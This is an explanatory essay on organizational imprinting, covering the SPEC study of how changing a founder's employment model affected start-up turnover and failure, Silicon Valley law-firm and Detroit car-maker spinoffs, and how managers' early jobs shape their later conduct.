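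There is also some evidence that founders acted on the ideas they described. In the 1996 study, commitment firms were more likely than factory firms to have started regular social events and background checks on applicants within their first two years, and star firms were more likely than factory firms to have offered stock options. These differences held after controlling for industry and size. But every comparison was with factory firms, so the tests mainly show that founders who relied on money set up fewer personnel practices than the others.

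If the founders did remember correctly, the result on the number of managers is better evidence of imprinting than the 94 matching firms. A match shows only that the founder and the current chief executive held the same ideas, and in many cases they may have been the same person. The number of managers is a fact about the organization, and the founder's ideas predicted it even though the current chief executive's did not. A new chief executive can quickly decide that the firm should run on teamwork, but that decision doesn't remove the managers whom earlier leaders hired.

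## What happened when start-ups changed their founders' model

A chief executive who adopts a new employment model still has to run the firm with people who joined under the old one. Two SPEC papers studied firms that made this change. In 2001, Baron and colleagues reported that the further firms had moved from their founder's model, the more employees they lost each year. In 2006, Hannan and colleagues reported that firms that had changed models failed at about three times the rate of firms that had not. If the changes caused the departures and failures, a founding model matters even to a firm that abandons it. But a firm may also change its model because it is already in trouble.

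### How many more employees left

Of the 173 firms then in the project, 101 supplied usable figures for the share of employees who left each year between 1991 and 1995. The average was about 13 per cent a year. Baron and colleagues compared these figures with the number of dimensions (attachment, selection and control) on which the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's.

A few firms had extremely high turnover, up to 100 per cent in a year. To keep them from dominating the results, the researchers worked with the square root of turnover. Their simplest estimate, from 93 firms, was:

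√(annual turnover) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

Squaring each result gives turnover itself.

| Dimensions changed | Square root | Predicted annual turnover |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.594 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.254 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.914 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 4.574 | 20.9% |

A firm that changed on all three dimensions therefore has predicted turnover about 14 percentage points higher than a firm that changed on none. The paper gives the difference as only 3.92 points, because it squares the gap between the two square roots (1.98) instead of squaring each one and then subtracting. With simpler numbers, 5 and 2 differ by 3, and 3 squared is 9, but 25 and 4 differ by 21. The researchers took the same shortcut in their other worked examples, so the effects are larger than the paper's percentages suggest. (Squaring the predictions also puts every row of the table about 3 points below the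 true average, but this leaves the gaps between rows the same.)

If everyone is equally likely to leave, a firm with 6.7 per cent annual turnover still has 76 of its first 100 employees after four years, while a firm with 20.9 per cent turnover has 39.

The estimate fell only slightly, from 0.660 to 0.644, when the researchers controlled for the founder's original model, the firm's age, size and industry, its funding and any change of chief executive. Firms also lost more people in years when the chief executive changed, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes of model. Employees seem to have minded the change in employment terms more than the change of chief executive.

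### Who left, and what it cost

After a change of model, long-serving employees might leave because the firm no longer offers what they joined for. Or the leavers might be recent recruits who were attracted by the firm's old reputation. If a firm known for its family atmosphere brings in timesheets and formal reviews, its reputation will still attract people who want that atmosphere, and they may quit within months.

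The firms reported how long their current employees had worked there, but not how long each leaver had. For each dimension of its model that a firm changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower, after adjusting for the firm's recent turnover. This suggests that mostly long-serving employees left, since a firm that lost mainly newcomers should have kept its veterans. Baron and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because it infers who left from who remained.

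They then tested whether turnover slowed revenue growth, using the 54 firms with complete data, and found that it did. For a firm whose revenue would otherwise reach $16 million in two years, the estimate implies that turnover 10 points higher would reduce that figure to about $13 million. But employees may also leave because they can see that sales are about to fall, which would produce the same pattern.

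Among firms with the same employee turnover, those that had changed their model grew slightly faster, though this could easily be chance. If both estimates are accurate, changing the model on one dimension has little net effect on growth, because the extra departures reduce growth about as much as the change otherwise increases it. These results therefore don't show that changing the model reduced revenue.

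### When a change can help

Baron and colleagues, following the sociologists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll, distinguished two effects of change. The **process effect** is the disruption caused by changing at all. The **content effect** is the gain or loss from what the firm changes to.

Suppose a bureaucratic maker of heart monitors, with 100 engineers, scraps its forms for software changes and lets teams check their own work. Five people leave in the upheaval, including two managers whose job was to process the forms, but eight engineers who were about to quit over the paperwork stay. The process effect adds five departures and the content effect prevents eight, so turnover falls by three. Leaving bureaucracy could therefore lower turnover even if every change is disruptive.

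The SPEC firms changed their models in many ways. The table below applies the paper's estimates for some of these changes to a firm that would have had 6.7 per cent turnover if it had kept its model.

| Change of model | Firms | Predicted annual turnover |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commitment or star to none of the five types | 5 | 14.4% |
| Engineering, bureaucracy or autocracy to none of the five | 10 | 8.4% |
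| One unusual combination to another | 8 | 14.4% |
| Engineering or an unusual combination to bureaucracy | 16 | 10.5% |
| Star to bureaucracy | 1 | 18.8% |
| An unusual combination to autocracy | 1 | 22.8% |
| Commitment or star to engineering | 2 | 5.2% |
| Bureaucracy to engineering | 1 | 1.2% |

The broad pattern is plausible. Firms that replaced the star or commitment model with a muddled one lost many employees, perhaps because their founders had made personal promises to early hires. Moving from one muddled model to another was just as bad, because employees went through the disruption without getting a clearer model.

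The most striking rows, however, describe one firm each. The paper reports that turnover was significantly lower in the firm that left bureaucracy than in firms that kept their model, but with only one such firm, we can't tell how much turnover varies among firms that make this change. Its turnover may have been low for those three years by chance.

Firms that were bureaucratic from the start and stayed that way had low turnover, and no other model had significantly lower turnover among firms that kept it. This complicates the idea that engineers dislike bureaucracy. Baron and colleagues suggest that the founders of the bureaucratic firms had planned for growth and hired people who would be comfortable in a larger company. One such founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive. If these firms did attract people who liked rules, dropping the rules should have upset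 those employees, but testing this would take data from more than one firm.

The distinction also means that a firm can be right to keep an outdated model. If switching would cause thirty departures and the better model would then prevent three a year, the firm would need ten years to break even. Baron and colleagues suggest that sticking to a second-best model may sometimes be better than moving rapidly from one best model to the next. The founder's model then persists because changing it would cause too many departures, even though nobody thinks it is still the best.

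### Failure, going public and market value

For the 2006 paper, Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001. They counted a firm as failed if it had disbanded, disappeared without trace, or sold itself in such poor shape that press reports treated the sale as a rescue or a disposal of assets. The people who judged those sales did not know which employment model each firm had. Of the 154 firms with full information, 28 failed.

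The researchers grouped firms by whether they had only changed their model, only appointed a chief executive from outside, or done both, and compared each group with firms that had done neither. For firms that had only changed their model, the estimated effect on failure was 1.18 on a log scale, meaning their hazard of failure was about 3.3 times (e^1.18) that of firms that had done neither. The ranges below, calculated from the published test statistics, show how uncertain the estimates are.

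| What changed | Firms | Failure hazard, compared with no change | 95% range | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Employment model only | 33 | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 9.1 | 5% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times | 0.2 to 4.8 | No clear difference |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 1.0 to 9.4 | 3% lower |

Suppose 100 firms keep their founder's model and fail at a steady 2 per cent a year. After six years, about 11 have failed. If another 100 change their model and fail at 3.25 times that rate, about 32 fail in the same time.

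In this example, selective survival would exaggerate persistence only a little. Half of the 200 firms kept their founder's model, compared with 57 per cent of the survivors (89 of 157).

Hannan and colleagues explain the results in terms of identity, by which they mean what people expect a particular organization to be like. In their account, a new chief executive may disrupt everyone's work for a while, but a new employment model breaks an understanding that people relied on when they decided to join. The data support only part of this explanation. Firms that changed their model clearly failed more often. But only 18 firms appointed an outsider without changing the model, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that an outsider might have cut the failure rate sharply or raised it fourfold. The study therefore can't establish that changing the model is riskier than appointing an outside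 chief executive.

If broken promises are the problem, a change should do most harm when the person who made the promise is still in charge. Growth in market value gives some support for this, as it fell further behind when firms changed the model without bringing in an outsider. The turnover study found a similar but weaker pattern. However, failure rates after a change were almost the same whether or not firms brought in an outsider.

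Of the 119 firms in that analysis, 42 went public, and changing the model had no clear effect on whether a firm did so. Among the firms that went public, changing the model also had little relation to their market value at the end of the first day of trading. After that, the market value of the firms that had changed grew more slowly than that of the others.

Hannan and colleagues calculated that after three years, a firm that had kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed it. Rigoglioso (2007), in an article for Stanford's business school, reported this as a difference of nearly six times. The figure comes from compounding 5 per cent a month over 36 months, which assumes that none of the gap closes. But the researchers estimated that about 2 per cent of any gap (measured in logarithms) closes each month. Allowing for that lowers the ratio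 to about 3.6, which is still very large. The researchers also didn't adjust for new share issues, which raise the total value of a firm's shares.

### The commitment firms that never failed

None of the 11 firms with commitment founders failed. The published table makes this look overwhelmingly significant, but the enormous test statistic arises because the group had no failures at all, which leaves the method unable to measure the uncertainty properly. A simpler calculation is more useful. Overall, 28 of 154 firms failed, so about 81.8 per cent survived. If commitment firms were no safer than the rest, the chance that all 11 would survive is:

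0.818¹¹ ≈ 0.11

That is about one in nine, and the result was probably less surprising than even this suggests, because a perfect record in another of the small groups would also have attracted attention. Four of the 11 firms had dropped the commitment model by the time of the interviews and still survived, so keeping the founder's model can't fully explain why all 11 did.

Commitment firms also went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms, and the evidence for this is better because the estimate is based on actual IPOs.

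Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the Talk*, looked more closely at the commitment model, using the 101 SPEC firms that had returned a survey on their personnel practices. Fifteen of these firms failed, but none of the eight with commitment founders did. By the same calculation as before, chance alone would produce no failures among eight firms about 28 per cent of the time. The link between commitment and survival also lost statistical significance when they controlled for industry and calendar time.

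Burton and O'Reilly asked whether commitment values worked better alongside matching practices, such as training, company-wide meetings or an orientation programme for new employees. They report that several of these practices reduced failure in firms set up by commitment founders. But no commitment firm failed, with or without the practices, so the practices can't have lowered their failure rate. The apparent benefit must come from differences among the other firms.

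They also raise the possibility that the commitment model did not cause these firms' success. Good managers may both prefer the model and run better companies, or founders whose firms are "sure bets" may be able to afford to be generous. In either case, copying the model would not make another firm succeed.

Hannan later went further than the published results. Rigoglioso reports Hannan's claim that bureaucratic and autocratic models led to the highest failure rates. In the 2006 estimates, firms with bureaucratic founders failed slightly less often than engineering firms, and firms with autocratic founders failed somewhat more often, but neither difference was statistically clear.

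### Did changing the model cause the harm?

The researchers knew the founder's original model and the chief executive's model at the time of the interview, but not when one had replaced the other. This matters most for the turnover study, because a firm might have lost a third of its engineers in 1991 and then changed its model in 1993 to stop the losses.

Baron and colleagues replied that people they interviewed often described cultural changes as divisive, but never as a response to high turnover. They also argued that a firm that is losing people is unlikely to replace one muddled model with another, or to introduce an autocracy. Finally, new chief executives mattered little once they accounted for changes of model, which suggested to them that the model was the real cause. These replies help but don't settle the matter, because desperate managers sometimes choose bad remedies, and firms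 that replaced both their chief executive and their model may already have been in the deepest trouble.

In the failure study, Hannan and colleagues measured both models before the failures they counted, so any change they recorded came before the failures. They didn't record later changes, so some firms they classed as unchanged may have changed afterwards. If changing is harmful, that would make the estimated effect too small.

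Showing that a firm changed its model before it failed doesn't rule out a hidden problem that caused both. The same trouble could lead a firm to change its model in 1994 and then put it out of business in 1997. Suppose 100 firms are running out of money, 100 are healthy, and changing the model has no effect on whether a firm fails. To try to save themselves, 80 of the struggling firms change their model, while only 20 of the healthy ones do. Later, 40 per cent of the struggling firms and 5 per cent of the healthy firms fail, whether or not they changed. Among the 100 firms that changed, 33 fail (32 struggling and 1 healthy). Among the 100 that didn't, 12 fail (8 struggling and 4 healthy). The firms that changed fail nearly three times as often only because more of them were already struggling.

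The researchers tested for this possibility. In the turnover study, they controlled for large falls in employment, changes in business strategy and crises that founders had reported, such as lawsuits, heavy losses and office closures. Changing the model was still linked to turnover. In the failure study, they looked for characteristics that predicted a change of model and found only industry, revenue and age, which they had already controlled for.

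They also made an ingenious argument from the stock market. If a change of model were only a symptom of trouble, investors should have noticed the trouble and paid less for the firm when it first went public. Investors didn't pay less for firms that had changed their model, yet those firms grew in value more slowly afterwards. This argument works only if investors could see the trouble when the firm went public, and problems with a product or a key customer might come to light a year later. It also covers only firms healthy enough to go public, so we can learn little from it about most of the firms that failed.

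Hannan's account of why firms changed their models makes hidden trouble more plausible. He told Rigoglioso that changes in managing employees were "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure". Rigoglioso adds that firms sometimes tightened their controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. A shortage of money could cause a firm both to change its model and to fail. Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, but a start-up can have growing revenue and still run out of cash. They also couldn't find revenue figures for 32 per cent of the monthly observations and entered them as zero. Their statistical controls probably removed some, but not all, of the effect of money trouble.

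The small groups mainly weaken claims about particular changes, such as the move from star to bureaucracy, which only one firm made. The general results on turnover and failure draw on many more firms. Hannan and colleagues looked hard for changes of model that helped, but found only a hint that firms that left the star model were more likely to go public. They argued that their sample could have revealed such benefits, since it had revealed other effects in small groups. This is only partly reassuring, because chance can make a weak effect look strong in a small group or hide a real one.

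Faulty memories could also make a firm seem to have changed models when it hadn't. A founder whom investors had pushed out might describe the original company as far more idealistic than it was, which would make the new chief executive's model look like a bigger departure. A founder still in charge, answering for both periods, might make the two sound more alike than they were. The researchers did have evidence that founders' answers matched the number of managers. In addition, the 33 firms that had changed models without bringing in an outside chief executive failed about as often as firms that had changed both model and chief executive, so the result doesn't depend only on comparing a founder's account with an outsider's.

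Finally, all the firms were in Silicon Valley in the 1990s, when engineers could change jobs without moving house. Employees who disliked a new model could leave easily, so the effect on turnover may be smaller where jobs are scarce. Hannan and colleagues replied that their broad results held in both the boom of the late 1990s and the bust that followed. They also argued that older firms might have even more trouble changing, because their employees and customers have had longer to form expectations. Both papers still called for tests in other places and other kinds of firm. Neither paper tested what happens when a firm adopts a new technology but keeps its employment model, so the tripled failure rate does not apply to that kind of change.

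### Has anyone repeated the study?

No independent study appears to have followed a new group of start-ups and tested whether changing the founder's employment model makes them fail. Burton and O'Reilly studied the original SPEC firms, so their work isn't a replication.

Replications are rare in this field generally. Krieweth, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Studies in Entrepreneurship*, searched for every replication published up to December 2025 and found 58. Only one concerned teams and governance, and it tested a finding about the boards of large listed companies. Only two original studies had been replicated more than once. Krieweth and colleagues suggest that researchers tend to repeat studies when the data are easy to get, and give less attention to topics that need private data or years of follow-up. SPEC needed private data, years of follow-up and hours of interviews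 at each firm.

Newer research on start-up employees has not filled the gap. Hsu, Hietaniemi and Hsu (2026), in *Towards a Strategic Research Agenda on Startup Labor Markets*, argue that researchers know much less about how start-ups hire and keep people than about how they raise money. They suggest, without offering data, that firms which repeatedly change direction may lose employees who run out of patience. This resembles the SPEC explanation.

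A new study could improve on SPEC by asking firms about their employment model every year and recording how much cash each had left. If firms with plenty of cash still failed more often after changing their model, money trouble would no longer be a good explanation for the higher failure rate.

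## Law firms and other companies founded by people who left a parent firm

Many founders start a firm after leaving another in the same industry. The old firm is called the parent and the new one its spinoff. The founders already know at least one complete way of running such a business, from how to price a job to who may sign a cheque. They may bring these routines (repeated, learned ways of doing a piece of work) to the new firm, which could then begin with practices that took shape decades earlier, under conditions its founders never saw.

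Testing this requires records of both parent firms and their spinoffs. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, found such records for Silicon Valley law firms.

### Following lawyers through a directory

Damon Phillips used the Martindale-Hubbell Law Directory, which lists American lawyers and their firms, to follow all 513 law partnerships in ten Silicon Valley cities from 1946 to 1996. The area had six partnerships at the start and 209 at the end. Because the directory came out every year, the data include firms that later closed.

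Phillips counted a firm as a spinoff if at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley law firm in the previous three years. This was true of 137 firms, or 27 per cent. Most of the others had founders with no recent local experience, though some of these founders had probably practised elsewhere.

The directory also gave each lawyer's rank. Associates are salaried lawyers who work under the partners and eventually are promoted or leave. Partners own the firm and share its profits. Name partners, after whom the firm is named, usually deal with the most important clients and help set strategy. Phillips assumed that founders of higher rank could take more with them.

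A directory doesn't record clients or routines moving from one firm to another, so Phillips inferred these moves from how similar the two firms were. Spinoffs founded by former name partners shared more practice areas with their parents than other spinoffs did, and their number of associates per partner was closer to the parent's. This ratio matters because partners make money by billing clients more for an associate's time than they pay the associate. But the similarity may not come from habit, since a name partner who leaves with a group of corporate clients may need much the same staff to serve them.

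### What happened to the parents and the spinoffs

A parent law firm was more likely to fail after one of its lawyers left to start a new firm. Its hazard of failure was about four times as high just after the departure and about twice as high seven years later. The increase was larger when the two firms did the same kind of work. Compared with a firm that had no spinoffs, the parent's hazard was about 1.5 times as high if the spinoff covered no more than a quarter of the parent's practice areas, and about seven times as high if it covered more than half.

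Part of this could be due to how Phillips defined failure. A partnership counted as failed if it shrank to one lawyer, so a two-lawyer firm could count as failed after one departure. However, the result held after Phillips adjusted for very small firms and for the share of lawyers leaving at each rank.

Lawyers might also leave to start firms because the parent is already failing. Phillips estimated each parent's risk of failure from features such as its size, age and growth, and found that this risk did not clearly predict whether anyone would leave to found a firm. This is some evidence against this explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because the directory would not show that a firm had just lost its biggest client.

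The spinoffs had an advantage over firms without a local parent for only about six years. The table gives Phillips's main estimates for the spinoffs, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Failure hazard | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spinoff in its first six years, against a firm with no local parent | 0.6 times | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Founder was a name partner, against an associate | 0.4 times | 0.2 to 0.9 |
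| Founder was a regular partner, against an associate | 0.5 times | 0.3 to 1.05 |
| Parent had recently failed, against a parent that had not | 2.3 times | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| Founders came from several parents, against one parent | 2.4 times | 0.9 to 6.7 |

Founding teams with a single parent firm were no larger than teams without one, and slightly younger on average, so general experience doesn't explain their early advantage. The clients they brought with them might. A name partner who leaves with ten good clients has a better start than an associate who leaves with none, even if neither copies any of the parent firm's routines.

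The size of the parent gives better evidence that routines matter too. If founders took only contacts and reputation, coming from a bigger firm should help at every rank. Doubling the parent's size lowered the spinoff's hazard of failure by about a third when the founder was a former associate or regular partner, but raised it by about 18 per cent when the founder was a former name partner. That increase may well be chance, but the difference between the ranks is statistically clear. Phillips's explanation is that people who have led a large firm are attached to routines that suit a large firm. A name partner used to committees and specialist departments may set them up again for a staff of five.

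Phillips also argues that spinoffs of failed firms did badly because they inherited the routines that had ruined their parent firms. This is possible, but they may have inherited those firms' poor clients instead. Some of their founders may also have started a firm only because nobody would hire them.

### How promotion practices passed to new firms

In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) used the same directories to study whether firms promoted women to partner. Promotion is a better test of copying because founders can't bring a promotion record with them as they can clients. Of the 134 spinoffs in the study, all founded after 1962, 18 had made a woman partner by 1996.

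For each parent firm, Phillips calculated the share of years before the founder left in which the firm had at least one woman partner. Suppose a firm opened in 1960 and had a woman partner from 1965 to 1970, and a lawyer joined in 1975 and left in 1980 to start a new firm. The parent had a woman partner in 5 of its 20 years, a share of 0.25, but the founder never worked with her. Phillips recorded the founder's years of personal contact separately, and did the same for women associates.

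The larger the share of years in which the parent had women partners, the more likely the spinoff was to make a woman a partner. But among spinoffs whose parents had the same history of women partners, those whose parents had employed women associates for more years were less likely to do so. Women therefore had worse prospects in the spinoffs of firms that had employed them only as associates than in the spinoffs of firms that had never employed a woman lawyer.

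How long founders had worked alongside women partners made no clear difference. Phillips concludes that founders mainly copied ways of organizing work, perhaps without knowing how these affected women. For example, a law firm might let parents work part-time but treat part-timers as less committed when it chooses new partners. A founder who copies this policy may think it generous and still end up with women only in junior jobs. This explanation is plausible, but Phillips did not observe individual policies. One result does support it. The parent's record of women partners had less influence when the spinoff's ratio of associates to partners differed more from the parent's.

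Founders might instead have chosen a parent firm that already shared their views. Phillips therefore controlled for the share of women at each rank when the founder joined the parent, and the results held.

A bigger problem is that only 18 spinoffs made a woman partner, while the statistical model had about 30 variables. Its estimates imply that spinoffs from a parent with a share of 0.25 would promote women at about nine times the rate of spinoffs from a parent with a share of zero. An effect that large is hard to believe from so few cases. Phillips found the same pattern when comparing the spinoffs with firms that had no local parent, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size.

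In that comparison, spinoffs were on average neither more nor less likely than other new firms to promote women, because the effects of parents with good records and parents with bad ones cancelled out. A researcher who ignored the parents' histories would have concluded that founders carried nothing over from their old firms.

*Falling Not Far from the Tree* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2019), a broader study, suggests that founders copy other practices too. It compared the practices of start-ups with those of their parents and of other established organizations. In about 70 per cent of the comparisons with other organizations, the similarity was lower than the average between start-ups and their parents. We would expect about 50 per cent if parents made no difference. So parents matter, but many start-ups are at least as similar to a firm their founders never worked for as to their parent.

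### Car makers around Detroit

Car making is a useful comparison because a departing founder can't take a factory along. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) traced the origins of all 725 firms that entered the American industry between 1895 and 1966. Of these, 145 were spinoffs, 120 were existing firms from other industries, and 108 had founders who had run firms in related industries such as carriages or engines. The other 352 had no comparable experience.

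Competition cut the number of car makers from a peak of 272 in 1909 to 9 by 1941. In their first few years, spinoffs closed about as often as the inexperienced firms, but at older ages many more of them survived. Among law firms, by contrast, the advantage came early and then faded. A likely reason is that a lawyer's clients bring in money at once, while knowing how to build cars well matters more once weak producers have gone.

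Four early firms around Detroit (Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, which became the core of General Motors) had 22 spinoffs between them, and 19 more firms descended from those. Ten of the twelve later entrants in the Detroit area that became leading producers were among these 41 firms. No inexperienced firm in the area lasted more than ten years, so being near Detroit was not enough for a firm to last.

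Coming from a car maker did not by itself give spinoffs a clear advantage over inexperienced firms, once Klepper accounted for how long the parent had made cars, whether it had recently been the country's largest producer, and whether the spinoff had visibly built on its parent's expertise. Better car makers produced better spinoffs, which fits the idea that founders inherit useful routines. But the best car makers may also have hired the ablest engineers, who would have built good companies wherever they had trained. *Scaling Production*, a conference paper that re-examines Detroit's rise, notes that Klepper relied mainly on firm survival, which can't separate these two explanations.

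Spinoffs have also done better than other new firms in industries besides cars. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, reviewed studies of many industries and found this pattern in disk drives, lasers, medical devices, tyres and wine.

### Founders who leave because they disagree

Founders probably do more than copy their parent firms, since some leave because they disagree with them. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) traces Detroit's success to quarrels inside the parent firms. Klepper and Thompson later collected the histories of leading spinoffs in three industries. Of the nine car makers they list, eight were founded after a dispute or a rejected proposal. At Olds Motor Works, for example, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car. The owners withdrew their support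 at the last minute, and in 1906 the two men left to make it elsewhere.

Klepper and Thompson explain such departures with a simple model. Managers disagree about the best strategy, and the firm follows a weighted average of their views. A manager expects the firm to lose value in proportion to the square of the gap between its strategy and the one he favours. He leaves when:

(strategy he favours − strategy the firm follows)² ≥ cost of starting a firm

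Suppose strategy is a number from 0 (tiny cars) to 10 (huge cars). An engineer favours 8 and has a quarter of the influence, while the owners favour 4 and have the rest. The firm chooses 5, so the engineer thinks the firm is losing (8 − 5)² = 9 units of value, and he leaves if he can start his own firm for 9 or less. If he had half the influence, the firm would choose 6 and the loss would be only 4, so he would be more likely to stay.

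The model helps explain why spinoffs are more common after another company buys the parent or an outsider becomes chief executive, since either change can leave experienced managers with less say. It also implies that people with mild disagreements stay, so a spinoff should differ sharply from its parent on the disputed point. It makes no prediction about the many practices that nobody disputed.

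The histories mostly cover successful firms, and they come partly from founders, who may prefer to remember a clash of principles rather than an argument about money. In the 2001 study, Klepper could identify a motive for only about 30 per cent of car spinoffs, and some of those motives had nothing to do with disagreement. So disagreements often led to the famous spinoffs, but nobody knows how often they led to the rest.

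### When founders copy and when they react

Even founders who left after a dispute usually kept much of what they knew. The law firm in the table below comes from Phillips's 2005 study, and the laser makers come from Klepper and Thompson.

| Spinoff | Parent | What the founders kept | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture Law Group | Wilson Sonsini | How lawyers dealt with clients | How the firm organized work, chose partners and shared profits |
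| Uniphase | Spectra-Physics | The helium-neon laser | Its size |
| Cynosure | Candela | The dye laser and the parent's research division | The laser's size and cost |
| Omnichrome | Xerox | The helium-cadmium laser | The parent's decision to abandon it |

When Xerox decided to move away from one of its products, the employees who founded Omnichrome disagreed and carried on with it. A researcher who later compared the two companies would find a difference, even though only Xerox had changed.

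Copying seems most likely when founders know only one way of doing something and have had no reason to question it. In Phillips's 2005 study, the parent's record on promoting women had about three times as much influence on firms founded by former associates as on those founded by former partners. Associates have usually worked at only one law firm and seldom hear partners debate the alternatives. They also have fewer clients of their own, so their new firms have more to gain from looking like an established one.

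Founders are more likely to react against their parent firm if they had the power to propose something there and were refused. Phillips argues that most partners leave for this reason, and gives the example of Craig Johnson, a partner who left Wilson Sonsini to start Venture Law Group. But rank alone doesn't predict this reaction. In the 2002 study, firms founded by former name partners were the most similar to their parent firms in their ratio of associates to partners, which Phillips later used to measure how a firm organizes its work. Perhaps senior founders keep the basic business model and change the internal rules they had fought over. To check this, a researcher would need to know what each founder had argued about before leaving.

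A new firm may therefore be shaped by its founders' previous employer, even when its technology is new. Suppose two managers leave Marlow Claims, the imaginary insurance office with the two-signature rule, in 2024 and start a company whose software settles claims automatically. If they left because the second signature slowed work down, they will probably drop it. They may still copy Marlow's rule that a named manager can freeze any payment, because they have never worked without one. If they left because Marlow ignored their warnings about fraud, they may build in more human control than Marlow had.

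The founding year alone would then be a poor guide to how the firm works. In *Imprinting through inheritance*, Ellis, Aharonson and colleagues studied several family trees of firms across two eras. They found that the founding era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation was, but had no such influence on later generations, which took after the generation before them. If control over decisions passes down in the same way, a comparison of firms founded before and after ChatGPT also has to record where the founders previously worked and what they disagreed with there.

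## Managers shaped by their early jobs

Like its founders, a new firm's first engineers, accountants and managers bring habits from earlier jobs. A career imprint is the habits and beliefs that a person acquires early in working life and carries to later employers. If such imprints last, a firm built around AI may start with ways of working that its staff learned before the technology existed.

Career imprints are hard to prove because people and their first employers choose each other. A cautious graduate may join a cautious firm and stay cautious for life without having learned caution there.

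### Baxter's managers in biotechnology

Monica Higgins of Harvard Business School developed the idea of career imprinting in a 2005 book about Baxter, a large American medical supply company whose former managers later led many young biotechnology firms. In Bridgespan's interview *Career Imprinting* (2016), she divides an imprint into capabilities, connections, confidence in particular ways of learning, and "cognition", meaning assumptions about how best to get work done. Companies leave a strong imprint when they hire many people and give them similar experiences, especially early in their careers.

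Baxter typically gave its managers responsibility early. According to getAbstract's summary of the book *Career Imprints*, a 28-year-old might learn on a Friday that he would be running a division in another country on Monday. Henri Termeer joined in 1973 and was general manager of the German subsidiary by about age 30, according to the Science History Institute's *Henri Termeer*. In 1983 he became president of Genzyme, then a small biotechnology firm. Gabriel Schmergel ran Baxter's international division before taking over Genetics Institute in 1981, when it had five employees. Running a distant subsidiary could plausibly prepare someone to lead a small company.

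According to the bookseller Powell's, the study covered 800 biotechnology companies and 3,200 executives, and compared Baxter with Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. Its main result, according to getAbstract, is that former Baxter managers helped launch about a quarter of new biotechnology firms between 1979 and 1996. This probably means a quarter of the firms that went public. *Where Do Alliances Come From*, a related paper by Higgins, also uses 3,200 career histories from those years, and they belong to managers who took their firms public. If the study uses the same histories, it leaves out former Baxter managers whose start-ups failed early.

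A quarter of firms is also less than it sounds. The study has about four executives per firm. If a firm counts when at least one of the four came from Baxter, and former Baxter managers were spread at random, they needed to make up only about 7 per cent of all the executives:

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁴ ≈ 0.25

That is still a lot for one company, but to judge it we would need to know how many managers could have left Baxter and each of its rivals.

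The study does little to rule out that Baxter simply hired unusual people. According to the Science History Institute, Schmergel came from Harvard Business School as a Baker Scholar, an honour for the top students in the class. He might have led a start-up wherever he had trained. The early independence Baxter offered may have attracted graduates who already wanted it. Once a few former Baxter managers had succeeded, investors may also have looked for more of them. So the case shows that many biotechnology leaders had worked at Baxter, but it is weak evidence that Baxter shaped them.

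### Chief executives who started work in a recession

Because people don't choose when they are born, researchers can use birth year to get around the problem. In *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, Schoar and Zuo (2011) compared American chief executives who reached working age during a recession with those who reached it in better years.

Schoar and Zuo used the year each person turned 24, the most common starting age, rather than the year they actually started work, because a well-informed graduate might wait for a recession to end. Only about a fifth of the executives started at 24, so this puts some people in the wrong group, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are. They also compared people only with others born in the same decade. Since recessions come at irregular intervals, someone who started in one can be compared with people a little older and a little younger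 who did not.

The analysis of careers covers 2,058 chief executives with nearly complete job histories, 21 per cent of whom turned 24 in a recession year. The analysis of management style covers 4,152 executives and compares each firm under different chief executives.

| Outcome | Recession starters, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Time taken to become chief executive | About 1.5 years shorter |
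| Sales of the firm they took over | About 20% lower |
| Pay in the first year, counting options exercised | About 16% lower |
| Capital spending | Lower by 0.4% of the firm's assets |
| Research and development | Lower by 0.4% of the firm's assets |
| Sales growth | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Effective tax rate | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| Return on assets | No clear difference |

At a firm with $1 billion in assets, a manager who started work in a recession would spend about $4 million a year less on buildings and equipment, and $4 million less on research. The differences are modest, but they appear some twenty years after the manager's first job.

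Much of a recession's effect on managers' careers seems to come through their first employer. Managers who started work in a recession were more likely to begin at a private firm, and the first public company they worked for had sales about 25 per cent lower. When Schoar and Zuo controlled for these two things, the difference in the size of the firm they eventually ran fell by almost half, and the difference in the time they took to reach the top fell from 1.55 years to 1.19. This fits the idea that the first workplace has a lasting effect on managers, though a small first employer might also limit a career by offering fewer contacts. The check covers only careers, so we can't tell from it whether thrift came from the first employer or from the recession generally.

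A board that wants to cut costs may look for a thrifty chief executive. In that case, appointing a recession starter at random would not have the effects in the table. But the firms' policies did not shift noticeably in the year before the appointment, which suggests that the new chief executive was needed for the change. And if boards did find their thrifty candidates among recession starters, thrift was very likely more common in that group.

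The remaining possibility is that different kinds of people went into management during recessions. Schoar and Zuo found no significant difference in degrees or Ivy League attendance, although the Ivy League estimate was very imprecise. About as many future chief executives started in a recession year as in a normal one. Schoar and Zuo accept that differences they could not measure may explain part of the result.

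### Employees hired in rich and lean times

A lasting imprint can be useful in some years and harmful in others. András Tilcsik studied this at two information technology consulting companies, using personnel data and employee interviews, and found that employees did best when later conditions resembled those in which they had started. As the University of Toronto explains in *Best job performance comes from match between first and later work experiences* (2015), people who join when money is plentiful may never learn how to extend a project when work dries up. People who join in lean times learn that, but may struggle to keep pace when business picks up.

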